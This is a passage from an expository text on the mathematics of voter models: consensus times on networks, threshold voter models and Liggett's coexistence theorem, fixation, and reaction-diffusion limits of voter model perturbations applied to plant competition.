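Graphs differ in how quickly these flips occur. The rate is *N* times the fraction of edges that join different types, so consensus takes longest where neighbours rarely disagree. On a ring that fraction soon becomes tiny, while in three dimensions about a third of the edges remain mixed for as long as the density is near 1/2.

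Chen and colleagues state the same identity for lineages. On any of these graphs, two lineages that start from a random pair of neighbours take (*N* − 1)/2 units of time to meet on average. On the ring of five sites the average is 2. On the three-dimensional torus, 34% of neighbouring pairs meet early and the other 66% take about 0.76*N* on average, so the overall average is again about *N*/2.

### When some sites have many more neighbours

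On uneven graphs, *W* gives more weight to well-connected sites, so a change at one of them moves *W* further. Sood and Redner, in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, calculated this effect for networks in which a site's degree says nothing about the degrees of its neighbours. On these networks, every site copies a 1 with probability close to *W*, so within a time of order 1 the density of 1s is about *W* among sites of every degree. After that, a site of degree *k* changes from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 at the same average rate, *W*(1 − *W*), so it flips at a total average rate of 2*W*(1 − *W*). Each flip moves *W* by *k*/(*Nμ*₁), where *μ*₁ is the mean degree.

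 Adding up the squared steps over all sites gives *W* a variance that grows at rate

$$2W(1-W)\,\frac{\mu_2}{N\mu_1^2},$$

where *μ*₂ is the mean of the squared degree. The complete graph has the same expression with 1/*N* in place of *μ*₂/(*Nμ*₁²). An uneven network of *N* sites therefore reaches consensus as fast as a complete graph of

$$N_{\text{eff}}=N\,\frac{\mu_1^2}{\mu_2}$$

sites. If half the sites have 2 neighbours and half have 10, *N*_eff is 0.69*N*.

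The effect is much larger on scale-free networks, where the share of sites with degree *k* falls as *k*^(−*ν*). For *ν* > 3, the mean squared degree stays bounded and consensus takes time of order *N*. For *ν* between 2 and 3, the mean squared degree grows with the network and consensus takes time of order only *N*^(2(*ν* − 2)/(*ν* − 1)). Sood and colleagues simulated a network of 200,000 sites with *ν* = 2.5 and a mean degree of 8, in which the sites of above-average degree started with one type and all others with the other. The densities of a given type among sites of degree 6 and among sites of degree 10 converged in under two units of time, and consensus followed after 1,742 units.

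Sood and Redner also measured how the consensus time grows with *N*. For *ν* = 2.5 the fitted exponent was between 0.67 and 0.68, close to the predicted 2/3. For *ν* = 2.7 it was between 0.77 and 0.79, below the predicted 0.82, and they attribute the gap to corrections that fade slowly as *N* grows. Consensus times were nearly the same on networks where the degrees of neighbouring nodes are correlated.

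The formula underestimates the consensus time for the star and for scale-free networks with *ν* < 2, giving a time of order 1. At time *t*, about *N*e^(−*t*) sites still have their starting type because their clocks have not yet rung. From a random start, consensus therefore takes at least about ln *N* on any graph. On the star, two lineages meet after a time of order 1, about 1.25 on average, but merging all the lineages takes about ln *N*. For 100 sites, that is a few time units. Under the pushing rule, an outer site receives a new type only about once in 99 time units, and consensus on the same star takes around 10,000.

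### Where the formula gives the right order

Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound that puts the formula in a different light. For sites that update at rate 1,

$$t_{\text{meet}}\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\sum_x\pi(x)^2)^2}{4\sum_x\pi(x)^2}.$$

If the weights are proportional to the degrees, 1/Σ*π*(*x*)² equals *Nμ*₁²/*μ*₂, which is the mean-field formula of Sood and Redner. The meeting time on real networks can therefore be of larger order than this, but not smaller. In terms of the torus calculation, the formula gives the right order when the clusters of meetings stay bounded in size and too small an order when they grow. On the two-dimensional torus, it gives *N* instead of *N* ln *N*.

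Clusters stay small on random graphs with prescribed degrees because two lineages that separate soon move far apart. *The voter model on the hyperbolic graph* (Fernley and Hirsch, 2026) combines known results to prove that the formula gives the right order of magnitude if every site has at least three neighbours, the number of edges is proportional to *N*, and the largest degree is below some power of *N* with exponent less than 1.

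Their own theorem concerns a much less favourable network. They scatter about *n* points over a disc in the hyperbolic plane, where the area of a disc grows exponentially with its radius, and join any two points closer than a fixed distance. Points near the centre become hubs. The degrees follow a power law with exponent 2*α* + 1, where *α* is between 1/2 and 1, and neighbours of a point are often neighbours of each other. Lineages also take a long time, up to about *n*^(2*α* − 1), to become nearly independent of their starting points. Even so, the expected consensus time on the largest component is of order *n*^(2 − 1/*α*), matching the mean-field formula.

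Fernley and Hirsch also let a site of degree *d* update at rate *d*^*φ*, with *φ* ≥ 0. A larger *φ* makes hubs change type more often and reduces their weight, which becomes proportional to *d*^(1 − *φ*). At *α* = 3/4, the consensus time is of order *n*^(2/3) for *φ* = 0, *n*^(5/6) for *φ* = 1/4, *n*/ln *n* for *φ* = 1/2, and *n* for all *φ* > 1/2.

In directed networks, *x* may copy *y* without *y* copying *x*, and a site's weight depends on more than its degree. For random directed networks with bounded degrees, earlier work had found the exact constant in front of *N* in the consensus time. *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (Avena, Capannoli and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to in-degrees and out-degrees drawn independently from a power law. The constant depends on both sets of degrees. It is again of the same order as the squared mean over the mean square, here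 of the in-degrees, where a site's in-degree is the number of sites that may copy it. The paper's simulations agree with the formula even when the mean degree is infinite.

The Fisher–Wright diffusion is less robust. In the same simulations, it describes the density only if the mean degree is finite, and proofs so far also require finite higher moments. When the mean is infinite, a few hubs hold a lasting share of the total weight, which violates the first of Chen and colleagues' conditions.

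### Where consensus takes longer

The Erdős–Rényi graph joins each pair of *n* sites independently with probability *p*. If *p* = *λ*/*n* with *λ* > 1, its largest component contains a fixed share of all sites. Koval, Peres and Trapman (2026), in *Meeting and coalescence times for random walks in the largest component*, prove that if every site in this component starts with a different type, consensus takes time of order *n*, the same order as in the mean-field case.

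They find that the time is still of order *n* when *p* is much closer to the threshold 1/*n*, although the largest component is far smaller. For *p* = (1 + *ε*)/*n*, with *ε* tending to zero but *ε*³*n* tending to infinity, this component has of order *εn* sites, and the mean-field formula would give a time of order *εn*. The component consists largely of paths about 1/*ε* long between junctions, with trees hanging off them. Two lineages that meet on such a path behave as they would on a line and meet again about 1/*ε* times before they separate. These repeated meetings raise the time to order *n*. At the threshold, the largest component has of order *n*^(2/3) sites, and the position of a single lineage takes a time of order *n* to become nearly independent of where it started.

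Just above the threshold, a lineage's position becomes nearly independent of its starting point well within the mean-field time, yet the mean-field order is wrong. Fernley and Hirsch conclude that comparing these two times is not a reliable test of whether the mean-field order holds.

A bottleneck has a stronger effect. Take two complete graphs of 1,000 sites each and connect them by a single edge. A lineage is at its side's end of that edge about one time in a thousand, and a step from there crosses the edge with probability 1/1,000, so the lineage changes sides about once in a million units of time. Two lineages on opposite sides need about half a million units before either crosses, whereas the mean-field formula gives 2,000 for a graph of this total size. Each half settles on one type within a few thousand units, and from an even start the two halves settle on different types about half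 the time. Both types then persist for hundreds of thousands of units, each occupying one half.

Sood and colleagues studied a version with many more connections. Each half had 10,000 sites. When each site had one link to the other half, the densities in the two halves drifted almost independently until consensus. With 100 such links per site, the densities converged within about 100 time units and then moved together.

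### Coexistence that lasts for a time much shorter than *N*

On a three-dimensional torus, the two types persist and are also mixed together. A torus of side 100 has *N* = 1,000,000 sites, and if each site starts as type 1 with probability 1/2, the average consensus time is about a million. At a time *t* that is long but much shorter than *N*, the lineages from a small window that were going to meet soon have merged. The others would probably never meet on the infinite lattice. On the torus they can still meet by wandering around it, but that takes about 760,000 time units, so at time *t* they end at separate sites with independent types. The window therefore looks almost exactly like the voter equilibrium with density 1/2, and about a third of its edges join sites of different types.

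The density barely changes in that time. Its variance grows by *u*(1 − *u*)/*t*_meet per unit of time, so the typical deviation from 1/2 is 1.8 percentage points at *t* = 1,000 and 5.7 points at *t* = 10,000. Over times of order *N*, the density *v* moves between 0 and 1 as a Fisher–Wright diffusion. The local pattern adjusts much faster than *v* changes, so until *v* reaches 0 or 1, a window resembles the infinite lattice's equilibrium with the current density *v*. For example, when *v* has fallen to 0.1, about 12% of edges are mixed.

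From the same start, a two-dimensional torus of a million sites keeps both types about three times as long, for an average of 3 million time units. The mixture is not stable, though, because the patches keep growing.

In a game on a three-dimensional torus, payoffs of strength *w* need a time of order 1/*w* to shift the density, while neutral fixation takes a time of order *N*. Selection that is too weak therefore has little effect before one type takes over, and Cox and Durrett prove that the effect vanishes in large populations if *w* is much smaller than 1/*N*.

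## Threshold voter models and Liggett's 1994 theorem

In the ordinary voter model, whether both types coexist depends on the dimension, because a site's flip rate is exactly the share of its neighbours that disagree with it. In 1991 Cox and Durrett introduced the *threshold-one voter model*, which changes only how the flip rate depends on that share. A site flips at rate 1 if at least one site within a fixed range *M* disagrees with it, and otherwise does not flip. Under this rule both types can persist on the square grid and even on a line.

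### Why the rule helps the local minority

On the square grid with nearest neighbours, the two rules compare as follows.

| Disagreeing neighbours | Flip rate, ordinary rule | Flip rate, threshold-one rule | Change in mixed edges after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | +2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −4 |

A single 1 surrounded by 0s disappears at rate 1 under either rule. Under the ordinary rule, each of its four neighbours turns into a 1 at rate 1/4, so the 1s gain and lose sites equally fast. Under the threshold rule, each neighbour turns into a 1 at rate 1, so the 1s gain sites four times as fast as they lose them. The same holds for a single 0 among 1s, so the threshold rule favours whichever type is locally rare.

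The last column shows the effect on patches. When a site with *k* neighbours flips, and *m* of them disagree with it, the number of mixed edges changes by *k* − 2*m*. The threshold rule most speeds up flips at sites with few disagreeing neighbours, and these are the flips that create mixed edges. The edge of a patch therefore keeps breaking up instead of just wandering.

### The exception on the line

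When *k* = 2, no flip can increase the number of mixed edges. On a line, flipping a site with one disagreeing neighbour leaves that number unchanged, and flipping a site with two lowers it by 2. This is why the nearest-neighbour line is the only case in which the threshold-one model still clusters.

Durrett gives the proof for a translation-invariant initial distribution. Let *u*(*t*) be the number of boundaries between patches per site. As in the ordinary model, boundaries can vanish in pairs but never appear, so *u*(*t*) falls towards some limit. If the limit were positive, any long enough stretch of the line would often contain two boundaries, and these would have a fixed positive chance of meeting within the next unit of time. Then *u*(*t*) would fall forever at a rate bounded away from zero, which is impossible because it cannot be negative.

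The advantage of the rare type still has an effect here. According to the bibliography of Liggett's work in Celebratio Mathematica, a 1992 paper by Andjel, Liggett and Mountford starts each site as type 1 with small probability *u*. The final weight of "all 1" is *u* in the ordinary model but close to 2*u* in the threshold model. A short calculation explains the factor of 2. A lone 1 disappears at rate 1 and gains a neighbour at rate 2, while a patch of *n* ≥ 2 sites grows at rate 2 and shrinks at rate 2. If we score a patch as *n* + 1, and as 0 once it has died out, the average score stays at its starting value of 2. Since the chance of survival tends to zero, the average length of the patch tends to 2 sites, compared with 1 in the ordinary model.

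### The conjecture and Liggett's proof

Cox and Durrett proved that the threshold voter model clusters on the nearest-neighbour line. They also proved coexistence on the line for *M* ≥ 4, on the square grid when the range is at least three steps, and in three or more dimensions for every range (Handjani 1999, *The Complete Convergence Theorem for Coexistent Threshold Voter Models*). They conjectured that coexistence holds in every case except *M* = 1 on the line, and Liggett (1994) proved this conjecture in *Coexistence in Threshold Voter Models*.

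The proof compares the threshold voter model with the *threshold contact process*, in which a 0 becomes a 1 at rate λ if there is a 1 within range, and every 1 becomes a 0 at rate 1 regardless of its neighbors. With λ = 1, both processes can be run with the same clocks. A 0 with a 1 in range then flips at the same rate in both. A 1 can always become a 0 in the contact process, but in the voter model only if there is a 0 in range. So if the voter model starts with a 1 wherever the contact process has one, this remains true at all later times.

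The contact process is easier to study because only one type needs to survive. Suppose that it has a stationary distribution *π* containing 1s. We start the contact process from *π* and the voter model from independent fair coin tosses, drawn together so that the voter model has a 1 wherever the contact process does. This is possible because a process in which every site flips at rate 1, regardless of its surroundings, always has at least as many 1s as the contact process and converges to independent fair coin tosses.

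From that start, the density of 1s in the voter model never falls below the density under *π*. The rule and the coin tosses are symmetric in the two types, so the same bound holds for the 0s. Averaging the distribution over a long time then gives a stationary distribution in which both types are present at infinitely many sites.

It remains to show that the threshold contact process survives at λ = 1, and it is enough to prove this on the line with *M* = 2. Enlarging the range or adding dimensions only makes survival easier, so the only other case to check is the square grid with *M* = 1. We compare the grid with the line by mapping each grid site (*x*, *y*) to the number *x* + 2*y*, which sends its four neighbours to the numbers one and two steps away on either side. We call a number occupied if any grid site mapped to it holds a 1. An empty number with an occupied number within two steps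 becomes occupied at rate at least 1, and an occupied number becomes empty at rate at most 1. The grid process is therefore at least as likely to survive as the process on the line.

Durrett describes the argument for that last case as a tricky generalisation of an earlier one. In 1978 Holley and Liggett proved that the ordinary contact process on a line survives when each infected site infects each neighbour at rate 2. They started it from a random arrangement with independent gaps between successive 1s, choosing the gap distribution so that the chance of finding no 1s in any given finite set could not rise over time. Liggett followed this plan for *M* = 2, which is harder because a new 1 can also appear two sites away and split a gap in two, whereas with nearest neighbours it can only shorten a gap from one end. He used a computer for part of the proof. A two-page correction appeared in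 the same journal in 1999, and later papers continue to rely on the theorem.

Comparison with the contact process also works away from the lattice. Mu and Zhang (2018), in *On the Complete Convergence of Some Threshold-One Attractive Interacting Particle Systems*, use it to prove coexistence on every regular tree with at least three neighbours per site. On the tree with exactly three, they show that the contact process survives even at λ = 0.637, a lower value than the comparison requires.

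### One equilibrium instead of a family

The ordinary voter model has one equilibrium for each density when it has coexistence. Cox and Durrett conjectured that the threshold-one model has only one, with density 1/2, and Handjani proved this. Let *α* be the probability that the process ever reaches "all 0" and *β* the probability that it ever reaches "all 1". From any starting configuration, the distribution converges to

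$$\alpha\,\delta_0+\beta\,\delta_1+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,\nu_{1/2},$$

where *δ*₀ and *δ*₁ stand for the two consensus states and *ν*₁/₂ is the limit reached from independent coin tosses.

If both types start at infinitely many sites, *α* and *β* are zero. So if each site independently starts as type 1 with probability 10%, the density of type 1 tends to 50%. A single 1 among infinitely many 0s may die out, and on the square grid it has a 1/5 chance of dying before it gains any site. It also has a positive chance of surviving forever, and if it does, the distribution in every fixed window tends to the even mixture. In the ordinary voter model, a single 1 on an infinite lattice always dies out eventually.

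Handjani's proof uses a different kind of lineage, which Cox and Durrett had constructed. At rate 2, each site *x* draws a random set with an odd number of members from itself and the sites within range, with all such sets equally likely. Site *x* then becomes 1 if the set contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If all the sites in range agree with *x*, nothing changes. If any disagree, the new type is a fair coin toss, so *x* flips at rate 1. These are the flip rates of the threshold-one rule.

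Traced back in time, a lineage now splits into an odd number of lineages, and two lineages that land on the same site cancel, because a type counted twice does not affect whether a sum is odd. From a coin-toss start,

$$P\big(\xi_t(x)\ne\xi_t(y)\big)=\tfrac12\,P\big(\text{some lineages of } x \text{ and } y \text{ remain after time } t\big).$$

Ordinary lineages can only merge, whereas threshold lineages also branch, and the branching can outrun the cancellation even in one and two dimensions.

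Handjani showed that the number of lineages either reaches zero or grows beyond any bound. When many remain, the number that end at a starting 1 is about equally likely to be odd or even, whether 10% or 50% of sites started as type 1. The starting density therefore doesn't affect the outcome. In the ordinary model, the number of lineages settles at a finite value, so the starting density always matters.

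The same loss of information occurs on trees. On a regular tree with at least six neighbours per site, Mu and Zhang's results imply that Handjani's formula holds for every starting configuration. A branch that starts with only 1s therefore ends up with the same even mixture as the rest of the tree, whereas in the ordinary model it keeps a majority of 1s.

Threshold-one copying is a large departure from the ordinary voter rule, and in one dimension a slighter advantage for the minority may be too weak to stop clustering. The *affine voter model*, an example in *A complete convergence theorem for voter model perturbations* (2012), interpolates between the two rules by giving the ordinary rate weight *α* and the threshold-one rate weight 1 − *α*. The rebellious voter model, a related one-dimensional process, gives nearest-neighbour copying weight *α* and mixes it with a rule under which a site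 can flip when the two nearest sites on one side disagree with each other. It clusters under pure copying (*α* = 1). At *α* = 0, independent coin tosses are stationary, so both types persist. Simulations in *Numerical analysis of the rebellious voter model* (2009) indicate that the model still clusters when *α* is slightly below 1 and that coexistence begins at a critical *α* strictly between 0 and 1.

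### When one disagreeing neighbour is not enough

We can also require more disagreement before a site flips. In the threshold-*τ* model, a site flips at rate 1 if at least *τ* of its *n* neighbours disagree with it. Durrett's lectures, written in 1993, give this picture for long ranges:

| Share of neighbours that must disagree | Behaviour | Status in the lectures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both types persist | Proved |
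| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | Clustering | Conjectured |
| Above 1/2 | Every site eventually stops flipping | Proved, for any range |

The value 1/4 comes from the border between an evenly mixed region and a solid region of 0s. A 0 at the border has half its neighbours in the mixed region, and half of those are 1s, so a quarter of its neighbours disagree with it. If a quarter is enough to make it flip, the mixture spreads into the solid region. Otherwise, Durrett expects solid patches to spread into the mixture. Andjel, Liggett and Mountford (1992) proved clustering on a line when the threshold for flipping is exactly half the neighbours. For *M* ≥ 2, a rare type is then at a disadvantage, because a lone 1 can flip but cannot convert any neighbour. As *u* tends to zero, the final weight of "all 1" becomes negligible compared with *u*.

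When the threshold is more than half the neighborhood size, every flip removes more disagreeing pairs than it creates. On an infinite lattice the number of such pairs is infinite, so Durrett gives each pair a weight that decays slowly with distance from the origin. The total weight is then finite, and each flip at a given site lowers it by at least a fixed amount, so no site can flip infinitely often.

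Durrett and Steif (1993), in *Fixation Results for Threshold Voter Systems*, call this outcome "fixation". Here the word means that each site stops flipping, whereas on finite graphs it means that one type takes over. The final pattern usually contains both types, which persist only because no site changes any more. On a line with nearest neighbours and *τ* = 2, for example, only isolated sites can flip, so any patch of two or more sites is permanent. On a square grid where diagonal neighbours also count, a rounded block of twelve 1s never changes if *τ* = 5, because each site in it has at most four 0s around it.

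Durrett and Steif studied the frozen pattern that forms when fair coin tosses set the initial types, *n* is large, and the threshold is *τ* = *θn*. They found a critical value of *θ*, which is 3/4 in two or more dimensions and about 0.647 in one dimension. Above it, most sites never flip. When *θ* is between 1/2 and the critical value, the final state consists mostly of large regions of a single type.

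The value 3/4 comes from the same kind of border. A 0 in a random region at the edge of a solid patch of 1s has half its neighbours in the patch. Those are all 1s, and so are about half of the others. About three quarters of its neighbours therefore disagree with it, so the patch can grow into the random region only if *θ* is below 3/4.

On a line a growing patch can also run into an obstacle. It stops if the next *n*/2 sites happen to contain a share of the opposite type above 2 − 2*θ*. For patches to cover most of the line, the places where they can start must be more common than these obstacles. A site can flip at the outset only if at least *θn* of its neighbours disagree with it by chance, which has probability of about *e*^(−*nI*(*θ*)), where

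$$I(\theta)=\ln 2+\theta\ln\theta+(1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta).$$

An obstacle involves half as many sites and has a probability of about *e*^(−(*n*/2)*I*(2 − 2*θ*)). The two are equally rare when *I*(*θ*) = ½*I*(2 − 2*θ*), which gives *θ* ≈ 0.6469, the value Durrett and Steif report. In two or more dimensions a patch can grow around an obstacle, so only the condition at its border matters.

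## Small changes to the voter rule: the reaction-diffusion limit

Threshold-one copying replaces the voter rule altogether, so the formulas for the voter equilibrium do not apply to it. When a rule differs only slightly from voter copying, the formulas still describe each neighbourhood of the lattice, and the difference shows only over long times. Cox and colleagues made this precise in three or more dimensions in *Voter Model Perturbations and Reaction Diffusion Equations*. In their theorem, the shape of a single polynomial determines which types survive.

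### Voter rates plus a small term

In a *voter model perturbation*, a site *x* of the other type flips to type *j* at rate

$$f_j(x)+\varepsilon^2 h_j(x),$$

where *f*ⱼ(*x*) is the probability that a randomly drawn neighbour has type *j* and *ε* is small. The extra term *h*ⱼ(*x*) depends on the types of a limited number of sites near *x* and may be negative, as long as the total rate is not. The copying distances must have no preferred direction, and long distances must be exponentially rare.

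The factor *ε*² makes the extra term act on the same time scale as lineages spread. A lineage steps at rate 1, so it takes a time of about 1/*ε*² to move 1/*ε* sites, and in that time the extra term acts on a given site about once. We therefore measure distance in units of 1/*ε* sites and time in units of 1/*ε*². For *ε* = 0.01, the copying rule changes by about one part in ten thousand, the unit of distance is 100 sites, and the unit of time is 10,000. In these units, lineages spread and the extra term acts at moderate speeds, while each site copies its neighbours 10,000 times per unit of time.

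Suppose that the density of 1s at the start varies smoothly from place to place. As *ε* tends to zero, the probability that a site near the point *x* holds type 1 at time *t* tends to *u*(*t*, *x*), the solution of

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta u+f(u).$$

The term with Δ*u* compares the density at a point with the density around it and evens out the differences, as in the flow of heat. The constant *σ*² is the variance of a copying step along each axis, which is 1/3 for nearest-neighbour copying in three dimensions. The *reaction term* *f*(*u*) is the average rate at which the perturbation changes the density:

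$$f(u)=\big\langle h_1(0)\,\mathbf 1\{\xi(0)=0\}-h_0(0)\,\mathbf 1\{\xi(0)=1\}\big\rangle_u .$$

Here ξ(0) is the type of the site at the origin, and the angle brackets denote the average over the voter equilibrium with density *u*. The voter rates do not appear because, in equilibrium, copying creates 1s as fast as it destroys them.

We average over the voter equilibrium because copying is much faster than everything else. The lineages from a small window merge or drift far apart long before the density changes, as they do on a large three-dimensional torus long before fixation. They also do so before the perturbation is likely to affect any of them. The window therefore looks like the voter equilibrium with the current local density. Part of the theorem is that the types near the point *x* at time *t* follow the voter equilibrium with density *u*(*t*, *x*), and that windows around different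 points are independent.

De Masi, Ferrari and Lebowitz had proved similar limit theorems for models in which neighbouring sites swap their contents very quickly, and Durrett and Neuhauser extended them. Fast swapping makes nearby sites independent, so the reaction term is the one for a well-mixed population. The voter model's fast copying instead leaves neighbours correlated, and *f* depends on those correlations.

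### Lineages that branch

The proof follows types back in time. In the new units, each lineage steps at rate 1/*ε*², and at a bounded rate it also reaches a *reaction event*, where the type may depend on several nearby sites. A new lineage starts at each of these sites. The types at the new lineages and a random number attached to the event together determine whether the original site flips.

The new lineages start only a few sites from their parent, and in three or more dimensions, random walkers that start close together either meet soon or probably never meet. Cox and colleagues allow a time of √*ε* for these early mergers. After that, the surviving lineages are more than *ε*^(7/8) apart, which is *ε*^(−1/8) sites, and with probability close to 1 no two of them meet before the next reaction event. If we count the early mergers as part of each birth, the lineages are random walkers that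 branch and never merge. As *ε* tends to zero, their paths become Brownian motions.

The walkers' movement gives the diffusion term, and the branching events give the reaction term. The early mergers have the same probabilities as in the voter model, such as *p*(0|*x*,*y*) and *p*(0|*x*|*y*), so *f* is a polynomial whose coefficients come from random walks.

### What the reaction term decides

In all the examples below, a lattice of only 0s or only 1s never changes, so *f*(0) = *f*(1) = 0. If *f* has at most one zero strictly between 0 and 1, and has nonzero slope at each of its zeros, the outcome for small *ε* is as follows.

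| Reaction term between 0 and 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Negative throughout | 0s take over |
| Positive throughout | 1s take over |
| Positive below a density *ρ*, negative above it | Coexistence, with density close to *ρ* |
| Negative below *ρ*, positive above it | 0s take over if the integral of *f* is negative, 1s if it is positive |

A type "takes over" if, whenever it starts on infinitely many sites, every finite box contains only that type from some time on.

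In the third row *ρ* is attracting, because the density rises when 1s are rare and falls when they are common. In the fourth row *ρ* is repelling, and in a well-mixed population the starting density would then decide the winner. In space, the outcome depends on which way a boundary between the types moves. Suppose that 1s fill the left side and 0s the right, and that the boundary keeps its shape *w* while moving at speed *r*, so that *u*(*t*, *x*) = *w*(*x* − *rt*). The equation becomes

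$$-r\,w'=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,w''+f(w).$$

Multiply by *w*′ and integrate over the line. The term with *w*″ contributes nothing, because *w*′ vanishes at both ends, and the rest gives

$$r\int (w')^2\,dx=\int_0^1 f(u)\,du .$$

The 1s therefore advance exactly when the integral of *f* is positive. The favoured type can spread from a single large patch where the density is on that type's side of *ρ*, because the patch's boundary then moves outwards at a steady speed. If the integral is zero, the boundary stands still and the method does not determine the outcome.

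The limit theorem fixes a time and lets *ε* tend to zero, but coexistence concerns a fixed *ε* and unlimited time. To prove coexistence, the proof divides space and time into large blocks and counts a block as good if its density is in the right range. From a good block, the equation moves the densities of the neighbouring blocks into that range within a fixed time, and for small *ε* the particle system does the same with probability close to 1. Good blocks then spread as in a percolation process with very few closed sites, and their share stays positive forever. The same argument shows that every stationary distribution in which both types are present has density close to *ρ* at every site.

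Takeover is harder to prove, because a solution of the equation gets close to zero without reaching it. Under the equation, the density of 1s in a large region falls to a small power of *ε* within a time of order ln(1/*ε*), but the errors of the approximation are then as large as the density itself. For the last stage, Cox and colleagues used methods from the earlier paper *Rescaled Lotka-Volterra models converge to super-Brownian motion*, which proves a limit theorem for sparse 1s. In that limit, the 1s form a random cloud that grows or shrinks at an average rate of *f*′(0). If *f*′(0) is negative, the remaining 1s die out within a further time of order ln(1/*ε*). A second block argument shows that the cleared region keeps growing.

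These arguments do not require the process to be attractive, so they also work for games, but they do not determine how small *ε* has to be.

### Two competing plant species

The classical Lotka–Volterra model describes two species whose members die faster when crowded, and each species may suffer more from its own kind or from the other. Neuhauser and Pacala (1999), in *An Explicitly Spatial Version of the Lotka–Volterra Model with Interspecific Competition*, put this competition on a lattice in which every site holds one plant. If the species are equally fertile, a plant of type *i* dies at rate

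$$f_i+\alpha_i f_{1-i},$$

and the type of a randomly chosen neighbour fills its site at once. The number *α*ᵢ is the strength of competition from the other species, and competition within a species has strength 1. Since *f*₀ + *f*₁ = 1, a 0 becomes a 1 at rate

$$f_1\,(f_0+\alpha_0 f_1)=f_1+(\alpha_0-1)f_1^2,$$

and a 1 becomes a 0 at rate *f*₀ + (*α*₁ − 1)*f*₀². At *α*₀ = *α*₁ = 1 this is the voter model. Near that point we write *α*ᵢ = 1 + *ε*²*θ*ᵢ, which gives *h*₁ = *θ*₀*f*₁² and *h*₀ = *θ*₁*f*₀².

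The square *f*₁² is the probability that two neighbours, drawn independently, both have type 1. For the reaction term, we therefore need the probability in the voter equilibrium that a site is 0 while two of its random neighbours are 1. Let *p*₂ be the probability that the lineages of the two neighbours merge without ever meeting that of the site, and *p*₃ the probability that all three stay apart. The three-site formula for the voter equilibrium, with the types swapped, gives *u*(1 − *u*)(*p*₂ + *up*₃). Subtracting the corresponding term for the other species, we get

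$$f(u)=u(1-u)\Big[\theta_0\,(p_2+u\,p_3)-\theta_1\,\big(p_2+(1-u)\,p_3\big)\Big].$$

With nearest-neighbour copying in three dimensions, *p*₂ is about 0.17 and *p*₃ is between 0.32 and 0.33. Durrett used these values for a site, its neighbour and its neighbour's neighbour, since the other two are random neighbours of the middle site. In a well-mixed population, *p*₂ = 0 and *p*₃ = 1.

If both species suffer equally from each other, with *θ*₀ = *θ*₁ = −1, the terms with *p*₂ cancel and

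$$f(u)=p_3\,u(1-u)(1-2u).$$

The equilibrium at density 1/2 is attracting, so the species coexist in equal numbers. Correlations between neighbours don't move this equilibrium, but they make the return to it three times slower. At *α*₀ = *α*₁ = 0.99, the equation predicts that a small deviation from 1/2 takes about 430 units of time to halve, compared with about 140 in a well-mixed population.

If the species suffer unequally, the correlations also change the outcome. When both *α*s are below 1, a rare species of type 1 increases if *f*′(0) > 0, and a rare species of type 0 increases if *f*′(1) > 0. Both conditions hold when

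$$m_0<\frac{1-\alpha_1}{1-\alpha_0}<\frac1{m_0},\qquad m_0=\frac{p_2}{p_2+p_3}\approx 0.34 .$$

In a well-mixed population *m*₀ is zero, and two species with *α*s below 1 always coexist. On the lattice, members of a rare species often have relatives next to them, so they face more competition from their own species than its overall frequency suggests. This reduces the advantage of being rare, and a species that is too weak a competitor dies out.

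When both *α*s are above 1 and (*α*₁ − 1)/(*α*₀ − 1) lies between *m*₀ and 1/*m*₀, there is a repelling density, and the integral of *f* decides. Outside that range, *f* has the same sign at every density between 0 and 1, so its integral has that sign too. By the identity *p*(0|*v*) = 2*p*₂ + *p*₃, where *v* is a random neighbour of 0,

$$\int_0^1 f(u)\,du=\frac{p(0|v)}{12}\,(\theta_0-\theta_1).$$

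The species that is harmed less by the other takes over, whatever the copying distances are. The table gives examples for the three-dimensional lattice.

| *θ*₀ | *θ*₁ | Well-mixed population | Lattice, close to the voter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 50% type 1 | 50% type 1 |
| −1 | −2 | 67% type 1 | about 84% type 1 |
| −1 | −4 | 80% type 1 | 1s take over |
| 1 | 2 | 1s win if they start above 67% | 0s take over |

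Neuhauser and Pacala had already proved that space shrinks the coexistence region, and that coexistence fails if one of the gaps 1 − *α*₀ and 1 − *α*₁ is more than *N* times the other, where *N* is the number of neighbours. They conjectured that the starting densities never decide the winner when both *α*s exceed 1 and differ. Cox and colleagues confirmed this near the voter model in three or more dimensions, and replaced the factor *N* with the exact limit 1/*m*₀, which is about 2.9 for nearest-neighbour copying. The smaller coexistence region makes it harder for ecologists to explain why so many plant species share the same ground, which was already difficult because plants all need light, water and a few minerals.

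The voter model has an equilibrium for every density, and the competition selects one of them. If *α*₀ and *α*₁ approach 1 with the ratio (1 − *α*₁)/(1 − *α*₀) held fixed, the density of the mixture approaches the attracting zero of *f*. As the ratio increases from *m*₀ to 1/*m*₀, that zero moves from 0 to 1, so every density between 0 and 1 occurs as a limit. *A complete convergence theorem for voter model perturbations* proves that for *α*₀ = *α*₁ slightly below 1, only one equilibrium has both types. As in Handjani's theorem for the threshold model, every starting configuration leads to this equilibrium, to "all 0", to "all 1", or to a probabilistic mixture of the three. The paper conjectures the same for unequal *α*s.

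The *latent voter model* of Lambiotte, Saramäki and Blondel, a model of consumer choice, has the same reaction term. A person who has just switched, for example by buying a new type of video player, will not switch again until a random waiting time with mean *ε*² has passed. If a person consults two neighbours within one such period, the first who disagrees causes a switch, and the second has no effect. The flip rate to type *j* then falls from *f*ⱼ to about *f*ⱼ − *ε*²*f*ⱼ², as in the plant model with *θ*₀ = *θ*₁ = −1. The reduction is greatest for a person surrounded by the other type, so it slightly protects local minorities. In three or more dimensions, even a very short waiting period therefore moves the population from any starting density to an even split.

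### A rare type that declines and still survives

In the plant model, *f* has at most one zero between 0 and 1, but Molofsky, Durrett, Dushoff, Griffeath and Levin proposed a model with up to three. All sites on a square grid update at once, and a site's next type depends on the number of 1s among itself and its four neighbours. The rule treats both types alike, so two probabilities describe it. From simulations and the well-mixed equation, Molofsky et al. conjectured a phase diagram with regions of clustering, coexistence and periodic behaviour, and one region that might have two mixed equilibria.

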